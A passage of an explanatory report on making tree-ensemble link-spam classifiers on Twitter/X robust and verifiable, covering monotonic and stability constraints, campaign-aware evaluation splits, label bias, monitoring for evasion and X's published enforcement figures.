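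The same fact makes monotonicity easy to check. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of ground movement in earthquakes, checking a whole ensemble directly took 480 seconds, while checking each of its 100 trees separately took less than a second per tree. This shortcut can't prove that the ensemble breaks a rule, though, because the other trees may make up for one that does.

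On links, standard monotonic boosting caught slightly more spam than the unrestricted ensemble, with 0.2 points more false positives, a small increase given the evasion it prevents. Chen and colleagues rated the cost of raising all seven monotonic features as negligible, since a spammer can, for example, simply send more links through the same redirector. In an ordinary ensemble, raising a feature this way may lower the spam score. In a monotonic one it cannot, so a spammer who wants to lower the score through these features has to reduce them, which usually costs more.

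The protection is incomplete because one edit can change several features. In the earlier example of three redirect chains, the connected component has eight addresses and a density of 7/56, or 0.125. If the spammer posts a fourth link that leads straight to the shared redirector, the component grows to nine addresses, which can't help the spammer. But its density falls to 8/72, or 0.111. Density isn't one of the seven monotonic features, so this drop may still make the link look more harmless.

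Monotonicity also gives little protection when spammers can easily raise or lower a feature, such as the number of hashtags. If more hashtags always raise the spam score, spammers can remove some. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) therefore recommends using either only features that are hard to change, or a monotonic classifier with features that an attacker can only increase. The second design suits malware because adding harmless code is easier than removing code that the attack needs. *More Is Never Less* (2026) also uses monotone learning against attacks that add content.

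Even malware attackers may be able to do more than add content. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers had the best proved accuracy against attackers who insert content into a file, but models trained to resist both insertion and deletion did better against unrestricted attackers. Link spammers are closer to unrestricted attackers, since they can remove redirects as well as add them.

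### What the proofs leave open

The high-confidence rule covers only links that score about 3.9 or more. The classifier flags every link that scores 0 or more, so a spam link with a score of 3 counts as detected in the 97.6% figure but has no guarantee against disguise. The team doesn't report what share of spam links score above 3.9, so it is unclear how useful the proof is in practice.

The rule for links is also weaker than the general formula, which accounts for an attacker changing all the easily changed features together. For Twitter, the team allowed only one change at a time, although a spammer can remove both hashtags and mentions from a post in a few seconds. Even if no single change could lower the score by more than 3.9, two could lower it by 7.8. A link would then need a probability of about 99.96% for its verdict to hold after both changes.

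Some features are hard to change one at a time. Hiding spam links among harmless posts, for example, changes both the link share and the number of posts, so the proof doesn't cover this simple tactic. The redundancy rule for accounts doesn't cover it either, because link share and number of posts belong to different groups.

The other limits are loose. The stability limit for links is 8, so the proof rules out a reversal by a single change only for links that score above 8, a probability of about 99.97%. The small-neighbourhood rule allows the score to change by up to 15. These limits prevent the worst behaviour of the ordinary ensemble, but they still allow a spammer to reverse almost any verdict.

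Tighter limits may reduce accuracy only slightly. For accounts, the team also trained stability models with limits of 4 and 2. With a limit of 2, the model caught 83.3% of the spam accounts and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 86.0% and 2.1% for a limit of 8. Under the tighter limit, changing one feature can't reverse the spam verdict on any account with a score above 2 (a spam probability of 88%), and changing any two can't reverse it on any account with a score above 4 (98%). The team reports no such comparison for links.

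A larger gap is that the high-confidence and stability rules restrict only the four features chosen as low-cost, all of which describe the post and account. If shortening a redirect chain is as cheap as Chen and colleagues rated it, a spammer can remove two redirects, without changing the hashtags, and get past the classifier without violating any proven property. An operator could add chain length to the low-cost features and retrain, but the new classifier might be less accurate.

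No link model obeys all the rules at once. The high-confidence model isn't monotonic, so a spammer who can't evade it by changing one cheap feature might still evade it by raising the number of addresses that lead to a redirector. Training for all the rules together may have been too slow on the largest dataset. Even for accounts, the team reduced the ensemble from ten trees to six when it trained for all five rules.

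### Faster checks for larger ensembles

Later researchers have mostly worked on checking existing ensembles. They mainly ask whether changing a chosen set of features, with everything else fixed, can reverse a verdict. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* that answering this is hard in general, even for a single feature. To exclude trivial reversals near the cutoff, they look for pairs of inputs between which the probability falls from at least 0.5 + p to at most 0.5 − p. With p at 0.48, that is a fall from at least 98% to at most 2%. An ensemble can therefore pass this test more easily than it can satisfy the high-confidence rule, which forbids a fall from 98% to anything below 50%.

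Their program averaged 8.3 seconds per feature on an ensemble of 80 trees, compared with 106 seconds for a more general solver. On 100 deeper trees, it averaged about 20 minutes, and some checks exceeded the one-hour limit.

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that the problem is hard even if each tree makes only one comparison. They still checked ensembles of up to 800 trees, and none of their 1,290 single-feature tests on two-class models ran out of time. Much of the gain comes from having the solver skip leaves that cannot affect the difference between the two scores. If no comparison on the way to a leaf uses a changeable feature, x reaches that leaf exactly when x′ does, so the leaf adds the same amount to both scores.

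Their program also ran faster when up to five features could change at once, because it had fewer fixed features whose values it needed to search. This is encouraging for Twitter links, where a realistic check should let all four cheap features change together. The check would show whether an ensemble is safe but wouldn't repair an unsafe one, and Varshney and her co-authors leave training less sensitive ensembles to future work.

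A counterexample may also be irrelevant in practice, because the solver considers every possible row, including combinations of values that no real link has. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) propose a measure called resilience, which lies between a test on particular examples and a rule for all inputs. They propose it because the result of an ordinary robustness test can depend heavily on which examples it includes. A classifier is resilient on an example if it classifies that example correctly and no permitted attack changes the verdict on it or on any similar example. In their illustration, a decision tree withstands attacks on 70% of one test set but only 40% of another that differs slightly, while its resilience is 40% on both.

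Varshney and colleagues instead steer the solver towards realistic counterexamples by favouring feature values that are common in the data and avoiding regions that contain no data. This reduced the average distance between the data and the counterexamples from 0.57 to 0.17. An operator could use such counterexamples to decide which weaknesses to fix first. But spammers can deliberately post links unlike any in the data, so an unusual counterexample isn't necessarily harmless.

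One counterexample also doesn't show how widespread a weakness is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions of the input space that contain one. A region is a set of inputs that fall on the same side of every threshold and so get the same score. Their program finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within half an hour each, about twice as many as the next best method. It finished fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 comparisons, but a link model with ten trees of five levels each has at most 310. However, the count gives every region equal weight, regardless of how many spam links it contains.

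Naik and colleagues also used the count to study regularisation, a common training setting that penalises complicated trees. On census income data, stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive regions with almost no loss of accuracy. Regularisation adds no training time, but it gives no guarantee about the regions that remain.

Another approach restricts the ensemble to make its robustness easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees use thresholds so far apart that an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree. A program can then analyse the trees separately and combine the results, which takes far less time than searching all combinations. Large-spread ensembles lost a limited amount of accuracy compared with ordinary ones but were usually more robust. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*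 (2024) extended the idea to boosted trees.

These ensembles are designed for attackers who can change features only by a limited amount. A spammer can set the number of hashtags to any value, so no spacing between thresholds is wide enough to protect against this change. Under the same principle, each feature that spammers can easily change would have to appear in only one tree. The difference between that tree's highest and lowest leaves would then be a stability limit for the feature, which could be calculated without a solver.

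## Checking and maintaining a detector on the live platform

Solver tests and proofs measure how hard a trained classifier is to fool, but not whether it will recognise a campaign that starts next month. Before trusting a reported detection rate, a reviewer should therefore ask how the researchers separated the training links from the test links, and who decided which links were spam.

### Why a random split isn't enough

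The studies of cost-aware training and global robustness both split the same collection of Twitter links at random, so links from one campaign probably ended up in both the training and the test data. This is an inference from the method, not a published finding, but arithmetic supports it. If a campaign has ten links and each has a 70% chance of going into the training set, the chance that a test link has none of its nine companions there is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. Even in a campaign of three links, a test link has a 91% chance of having at least one companion in the training set.

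These companions have the same component size and density as the test link. If every training link in a component of 1,374 addresses is spam, a tree can isolate that size with two thresholds and classify the component's test links correctly without learning anything about spam in general. The ordinary model's true positive rate of 99.7% may therefore mostly measure how well it finds more links from known campaigns. A platform needs that ability too, but finding new campaigns is harder.

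### Splitting by date and by campaign

In a split by date, researchers train the classifier on links from before a chosen date and test it on later ones, as Lee and Kim did with WarningBird. For a realistic test, they must also compute each feature from the data the platform had when the link appeared. A component with 500 links in the finished dataset had only one when the campaign began, so its size and in-degree were much smaller then. A detector that needs the finished component would flag the links too late to protect most users. The training labels must also be those available on the day of the split.

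Splitting the data by date alone doesn't stop long campaigns from appearing in both the training and test sets. Chu, Widjaja and Wang (2012), in *Detecting Social Spam Campaigns on Twitter*, collected 8 million posts with links between February and April 2011 and grouped posts whose links led to the same final page. They labelled 744 of these groups as spam campaigns and 580 as legitimate. About 60% of each kind stayed active for at least 30 days. If testing starts the day after training ends, many test links will come from campaigns that are also in the training data. The problem may be less severe for smaller campaigns, since Chu and colleagues deliberately chose large ones.

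A split by campaign puts all of a campaign's links on the same side. For redirect data, the connected component is a natural unit for the split. Researchers first have to remove addresses that unrelated people share, such as public link shorteners, because these would join most links into one component. If they remove too many, one campaign breaks into several components, which can fall on both sides of the split. Grouping links by final page can also divide a campaign, since one campaign may use many landing pages.

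The strictest test combines the two methods by training the classifier on everything known by a certain day and testing it on later links from new campaigns. Researchers can report results for later links from old campaigns separately. A detector that does well only on old campaigns may still be worth running, but it will need new examples whenever a new spammer arrives.

### Unfamiliar botnets

Detectors of automated accounts show how large the difference can be. *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) combined more than 1.5 million bots from about 20 sources, including earlier studies and attacks on two journalists. The title stands for "leave one botnet out", because the researchers trained a classifier on real users and every class of bot except one, then tested it on the missing class.

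One study trained boosted trees to detect bots from 30 features of accounts and posts. Its best model was 97.84% accurate on a random split, but three very large classes supplied most of the bots in that test. On a balanced set with 500 bots from each class, accuracy was 93.93%. The study then left each of 13 classes out of training in turn, repeating each test 100 times. On average, the classifier caught only 57.5% of the bots in the missing class, and for three classes it caught about 2% or less.

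Echeverría and colleagues also measured how quickly the classifier improved when they added a few bots of the missing kind to the training data:

| Kind of bot | Caught with no examples | With 8 | With 32 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty botnet | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Bots that post quotes from Star Wars novels | 59.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Job-offer spam | 4.0% | 85.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
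| Links to scam sites | 1.7% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Bots caught with decoy accounts | 80.0% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 13 classes | 58% | 75% | 83% | 92% |

A few dozen examples are often enough, but not for the bots that posted links to scam sites, the closest to link spam. The classifier missed nearly all of these bots at first and still missed half after 32 examples. It caught the Bursty botnet without any examples, perhaps because accounts that post for two minutes and then stop look unlike ordinary users.

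The paper compares the 57.5% with 94.3% for a classifier trained on all classes. The second figure hardly varies from class to class, so it may be the accuracy on the whole test set, including real users. The average of 92% with 256 examples is probably a fairer comparison, and it is still more than 30 percentage points above the 57.5%.

These results may overstate how much a detector's performance drops from one month to the next, because bots from such different sources probably have less in common than successive campaigns by one spammer. The results also concern accounts, and features of servers and redirect chains might carry over better to new campaigns, since many kinds of spammer save money by reusing infrastructure. Splitting the existing link data by connected component would test this.

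### Labels based on what the platform already caught

Any split also depends on correct labels. Researchers often use Twitter's suspensions as labels, which trains a classifier to imitate the platform's past decisions, including its mistakes. The platform's own models can have the same problem. In a transparency report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, X writes that its model for detecting abuse learns from violations it detected in the past.

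In an invented example, spammers post 1,000 links and the platform suspends the accounts behind 600 of them. A new detector flags 570 of those 600 links and 100 of the other 400. Measured against the suspension labels, its true positive rate is 95% and the other 100 links it flagged count as false positives. Its real true positive rate is 67%, because it caught 670 of the 1,000 spam links. A detector that copied the platform's decisions would have a true positive rate of 100% and no false positives on the same labels, although it would catch only 60% of the spam.

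Labels also arrive late, since blocklists can take days or weeks to list a spam link. If an operator retrains the classifier every night, much of the newest spam enters the training data labelled as harmless. The classifier then learns to let current campaigns through. Waiting three weeks for better labels avoids this, but leaves the classifier three weeks out of date.

An operator could add confirmed spam to the training data immediately but wait several weeks before treating a link as harmless. The most recent training examples would then all be spam, and the classifier might learn to flag anything new, such as links to a website that opened last week. Adding some recent, hand-checked harmless links would correct this.

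Reviewers can also estimate how much spam a detector misses by manually checking a random sample of the links it passes. Suppose they check 2,000 of the 14 million links passed in a day and find ten spam links. That suggests the detector missed about 70,000 spam links that day, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34,000 to 129,000. If it correctly flagged 800,000 spam links on the same day, its true positive rate is about 92%, and probably between 86% and 96%. Cloaking can mislead reviewers as well as crawlers, so reviewers should open the links from ordinary home connections.

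X describes a different check in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, a letter to British MPs from a director in its government affairs team (Fernández, 2026). According to the letter, people review samples item by item before X launches an automated system, to confirm that its precision is acceptable. Precision depends only on the flagged items, so this check can reveal false alarms but not missed spam.

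### The cost of checking every link

A detector that follows redirects also has to keep up with the volume of links on the platform. Thomas, Grier, Ma and their co-authors studied this with Monarch, a system that visits links as users submit them. In *Design and Evaluation of a Real-Time URL Spam Filtering Service* (2011), they estimated that it could check Twitter's 15 million daily links for just under $800 a day, or about one cent for every 190 links. Computing prices and web pages have changed so much since then that this figure is mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a large platform could afford to visit every link.

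Speed is harder to achieve. Fifteen million links a day is an average of 174 per second. If each visit takes five seconds, the system has to run about 870 visits at once, and more at busy times. The platform must also either delay each post by five seconds or publish it before the check finishes. Because links on Twitter go through t.co, the platform can publish immediately and block the link later, although a few users will click it before it is blocked.

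The Monarch study also found that the characteristics of email spam didn't carry over to Twitter spam. They differed partly in how spammers abused public web hosting and redirect services. An operator can compute most redirect features for links from either source, but shouldn't assume that a classifier trained on email spam will work on Twitter.

False alarms may cost more than the computing. The table uses the earlier estimate of 14.13 million harmless links a day. The last column assumes that everyone whose harmless link the platform blocks appeals, and that one employee can decide 800 appeals a day:

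| False positive rate | Harmless links blocked per day | Employees needed for appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 141,300 | 177 |
| 0.1% | 14,130 | 18 |

A reviewer should therefore ask for the true positive rate at a false positive rate the platform can accept, and for the number of false positives behind that rate. Chen and colleagues' test set has 71,070 harmless links, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 71 false positives. If 30 of them lead to the same news site, the estimate depends heavily on whether that site happens to be in the sample.

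An operator can also use several cutoffs. According to Fernández, X's systems typically act automatically on high-confidence cases and send less certain ones to human reviewers. The cutoffs depend on how serious a violation is and how easily X can reverse a mistake. For instance, showing a warning page before a legitimate link does much less harm than suspending the account that posted it.

Software errors can harm legitimate users even when the cutoff is well chosen. In March 2026, a bug in X's anti-spam measures locked some legitimate users out of their accounts, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026). X said it had restored 99% of the suspended accounts. Releasing a new version of the detector to a small share of users first would limit the damage from such a bug.

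### How spammers avoid the detector altogether

Spammers can evade a link classifier without changing any of the features it uses if they reach people in a way that it doesn't check. The number of flagged links then falls, just as it would if the defence were working. User reports can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a detector flags 60,000 links a day in one week and 30,000 a day two weeks later. If user reports of spam also fall over that period, from 4,000 to 2,000 a day, there is probably less spam, but if they stay at 4,000, spammers have probably found a way around the detector.

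Reports are an imperfect signal because few people report spam and some reports are malicious. In late 2024, reports of child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity on the platform rose because of fake and malicious reporting, according to X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*. Spammers could similarly report harmless links to confuse a detector that uses reports as labels. An operator should give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were correct, and compare them with other signals:

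| What spammers do | What the operator may notice |
|---|---|
| Post from hijacked accounts | Logins from new devices shortly before the spam, and more successful appeals by the real owners |
| Use trusted hosting or link services | Reports of links whose redirect chains look normal, many of them on the same few services |
| Put the address or a phone number in an image | More reports of posts without links |
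| Move to replies | Fewer flagged links in ordinary posts, but steady or rising reports of replies |
| Move to direct messages | More reports from recipients about accounts that post little in public |

The operator can't block a whole trusted service that spammers use, because harmless users depend on it too. Server features are also less useful here, because a large hosting company keeps thousands of harmless sites on the same machines as a scam. The operator therefore has to judge each page or account individually, and can ask the hosting company to remove a scam page.

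A link classifier can't assess a post that has no link. Imam lists image spam and phone-number spam among the types found on social networks. Chu and colleagues assumed that posts without links weren't spam. This was a reasonable shortcut in 2011, but it would now keep researchers from seeing spammers switch to these other types.

In October 2025, X removed 1.7 million bots that were posting spam replies. It then began targeting spam in direct messages, including phishing links, according to Analytics Insight's *X Removes 1.7 Million Bots in Major Cleanup Drive*. The article doesn't report whether the earlier removals had caused spammers to move to direct messages. Direct messages are harder for outside researchers to study because they aren't public.

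### Updating the detector

Once an operator notices a new tactic, a handwritten rule is usually the fastest response. Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* describes a system the company built for this purpose. Engineers could write rules that took effect immediately and stopped some spam before it appeared on the site. X still uses simple rules, based on common patterns of behaviour or text, to react to new kinds of violations.

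The rule gives the operator time to collect examples and retrain the classifier. The LOBO results suggest starting with a few dozen examples and checking whether they are enough. But if the operator labels only the posts that match the rule, the classifier may learn little more than the rule itself. The operator should also look for examples that the rule missed, such as differently worded posts from the same accounts.

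The operator should test each new version on old campaigns as well as recent ones, since spammers can return to a tactic after a classifier stops detecting it. The operator also has to repeat the robustness tests, because retraining changes the thresholds. The cost of evading the old version may not apply to the new one, and a proof covers only the exact ensemble that the solver checked. The link classifiers with proved properties took a median of three days to train, which is too slow for daily updates. An operator could keep such a classifier as a stable base and more often update a second one that trains faster.

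Cost ratings also become outdated. Old accounts have become cheap, for example, so a classifier that relies on account age needs a new rating for that feature even if its accuracy on recent links hasn't changed.

Fernández writes that after release, X monitors the number of actions, the share of users who appeal, how often appeals succeed, and user reports. Engineers investigate large changes in either direction, which is sensible because a sudden rise in successful appeals suggests false alarms, while a sudden drop in actions may mean that spammers have adapted.

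### X's enforcement in 2025 and 2026

X publishes large enforcement figures, but they are hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported that X suspended 464 million accounts for spam in the first half of 2024. X reports 335.7 million suspensions for the second half, all but 183,343 of them automatic. Together, these figures match the 799 million for 2024 that Fernández gave MPs in March 2026 (transcript of the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy*, 2026).

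His letter from the following month contains different figures:

| Period | Accounts suspended | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 464 million | Fortune |
| July to December 2024 | 335.7 million | X |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 465.9 million | Fernández |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 282.6 million | Fernández |

The 465.9 million would have to include the 464 million from the first half of 2024, leaving only about 2 million for the other six months. More than 330 million suspensions, almost all of those from the second half of 2024, would then have happened between October and December. But the letter gives only 282.6 million for the whole year that began in October.

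Different definitions may explain part of the discrepancy. The letter's first figure is for "platform manipulation and spam" and the second is for "multiple accounts and coordination". X's current rules list bulk posting and scams separately from coordination, so the second figure may leave out a lot of link spam. The letter doesn't explain the difference, and the apparent year-to-year fall is not evidence that spam declined.

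More recent figures have the same problem. Social Media Today reported that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute in April 2026, or about 300,000 a day. In the second half of 2024, the average was about 1.8 million a day. There may have been less spam, X may have caught less of it, or X may have counted differently.

Suspension counts also don't measure how much spam users see. Fernández told the MPs that X blocks billions of attempts to create accounts every day and takes many of its actions against spam before an account has posted anything. In its H2 2024 report, X warns that its enforcement data may include false positives and don't account for false negatives. X also leaves spam out of its count of user reports, so outsiders can't compare spam reports with suspensions over time.

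X's H2 2024 report lists suspended accounts and 66.8 million labels under spam, but not how many links X blocked. X's rules prohibit scams and unsolicited bulk posting, and penalties range from an anti-spam challenge or reduced reach to suspension. In a risk assessment for the EU, X (2025) acknowledges that it may recommend a post or account until its systems flag it. A spam link that the detector misses can therefore reach people who don't follow the spammer. The public version of the assessment omits spam's share of all enforcement actions.

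### Spam written by chatbots

X has recently put much of its effort into fighting automated accounts. Montti (2026) reported in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* that the company spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. Machine-written replies cost very little to produce, so rules that target repeated wording are unlikely to stop them for long.

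X has instead restricted automation itself. Fernández told MPs that developers may no longer program automated replies through X's official interface unless someone mentions their account. According to Social Media Today, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, has also warned that X will probably suspend an account and all associated accounts if "a human is not tapping on the screen".

MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reports that since October 2026, X may also ask accounts that look automated to pass a "liveness check", a test that a real person is present. This could make large numbers of fake accounts harder to run, because someone would have to take the test for each flagged account. How much harder depends on how often X asks and how easily spammers can fake the test or pay people to take it. A single check also wouldn't stop a spammer who takes over an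 account after its owner passes.

Fernández describes a hybrid system that X uses to enforce its rules in general, combining language models with other machine-learning models and handwritten rules. A language model can judge the meaning of a post even if its wording is new, but a post with harmless-looking text may still link to a scam. Checking the redirect chain therefore remains useful.

### What outsiders can check

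Most research on Twitter spam depended on data that the company provided free or at low cost. Twitter also gave selected researchers data on accounts it had removed. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Twitter released six datasets on foreign influence networks on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. In 2023, the company ended free research access to its API.

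In his letter, Fernández directs researchers to a pay-per-use version of the interface. He writes that the older pricing made small studies difficult and that the new system has no monthly caps. Costs still rise with use, which matters because link spam campaigns are hard to see in small samples. Bell and colleagues, for example, needed 182 million posts to measure how long harmful links stayed off Google's blocklist.

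Researchers' access to X's data may improve in the EU. The European Commission found X in breach of the Digital Services Act and on 16 July 2026 accepted the company's plan for meeting its obligations on transparency and data access, which the Commission describes as a step towards monitoring the platform's risks to society (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The plan's usefulness for detecting spam links depends on whether researchers can get large samples of posts, including ones that X has removed.

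Outsiders can also test a platform's defences by experiment. Each year, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues buy fake engagement and assess how well platforms block new fake accounts, remove existing ones and respond to reports. This measures the whole defence without access to its software, but it can't show whether a classifier, a handwritten rule or a user report led to a removal. Results for bought likes and comments also may not apply to scam links.

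Nobody outside X can currently tell which classifiers it uses for links, what features they rely on or how robust they are. When MPs asked how X detects coordinated fake accounts, Fernández mentioned account and technical signals but declined to give details, because they might give bad actors "playbooks" for evasion. Secrecy makes it harder for spammers to choose the easiest disguise, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether X's classifiers would withstand spammers who worked out the details for themselves. X could have an auditor run the evasion tests in confidence and publish only the resulting error rates and how difficult evasion was, which would reveal little that spammers could use.
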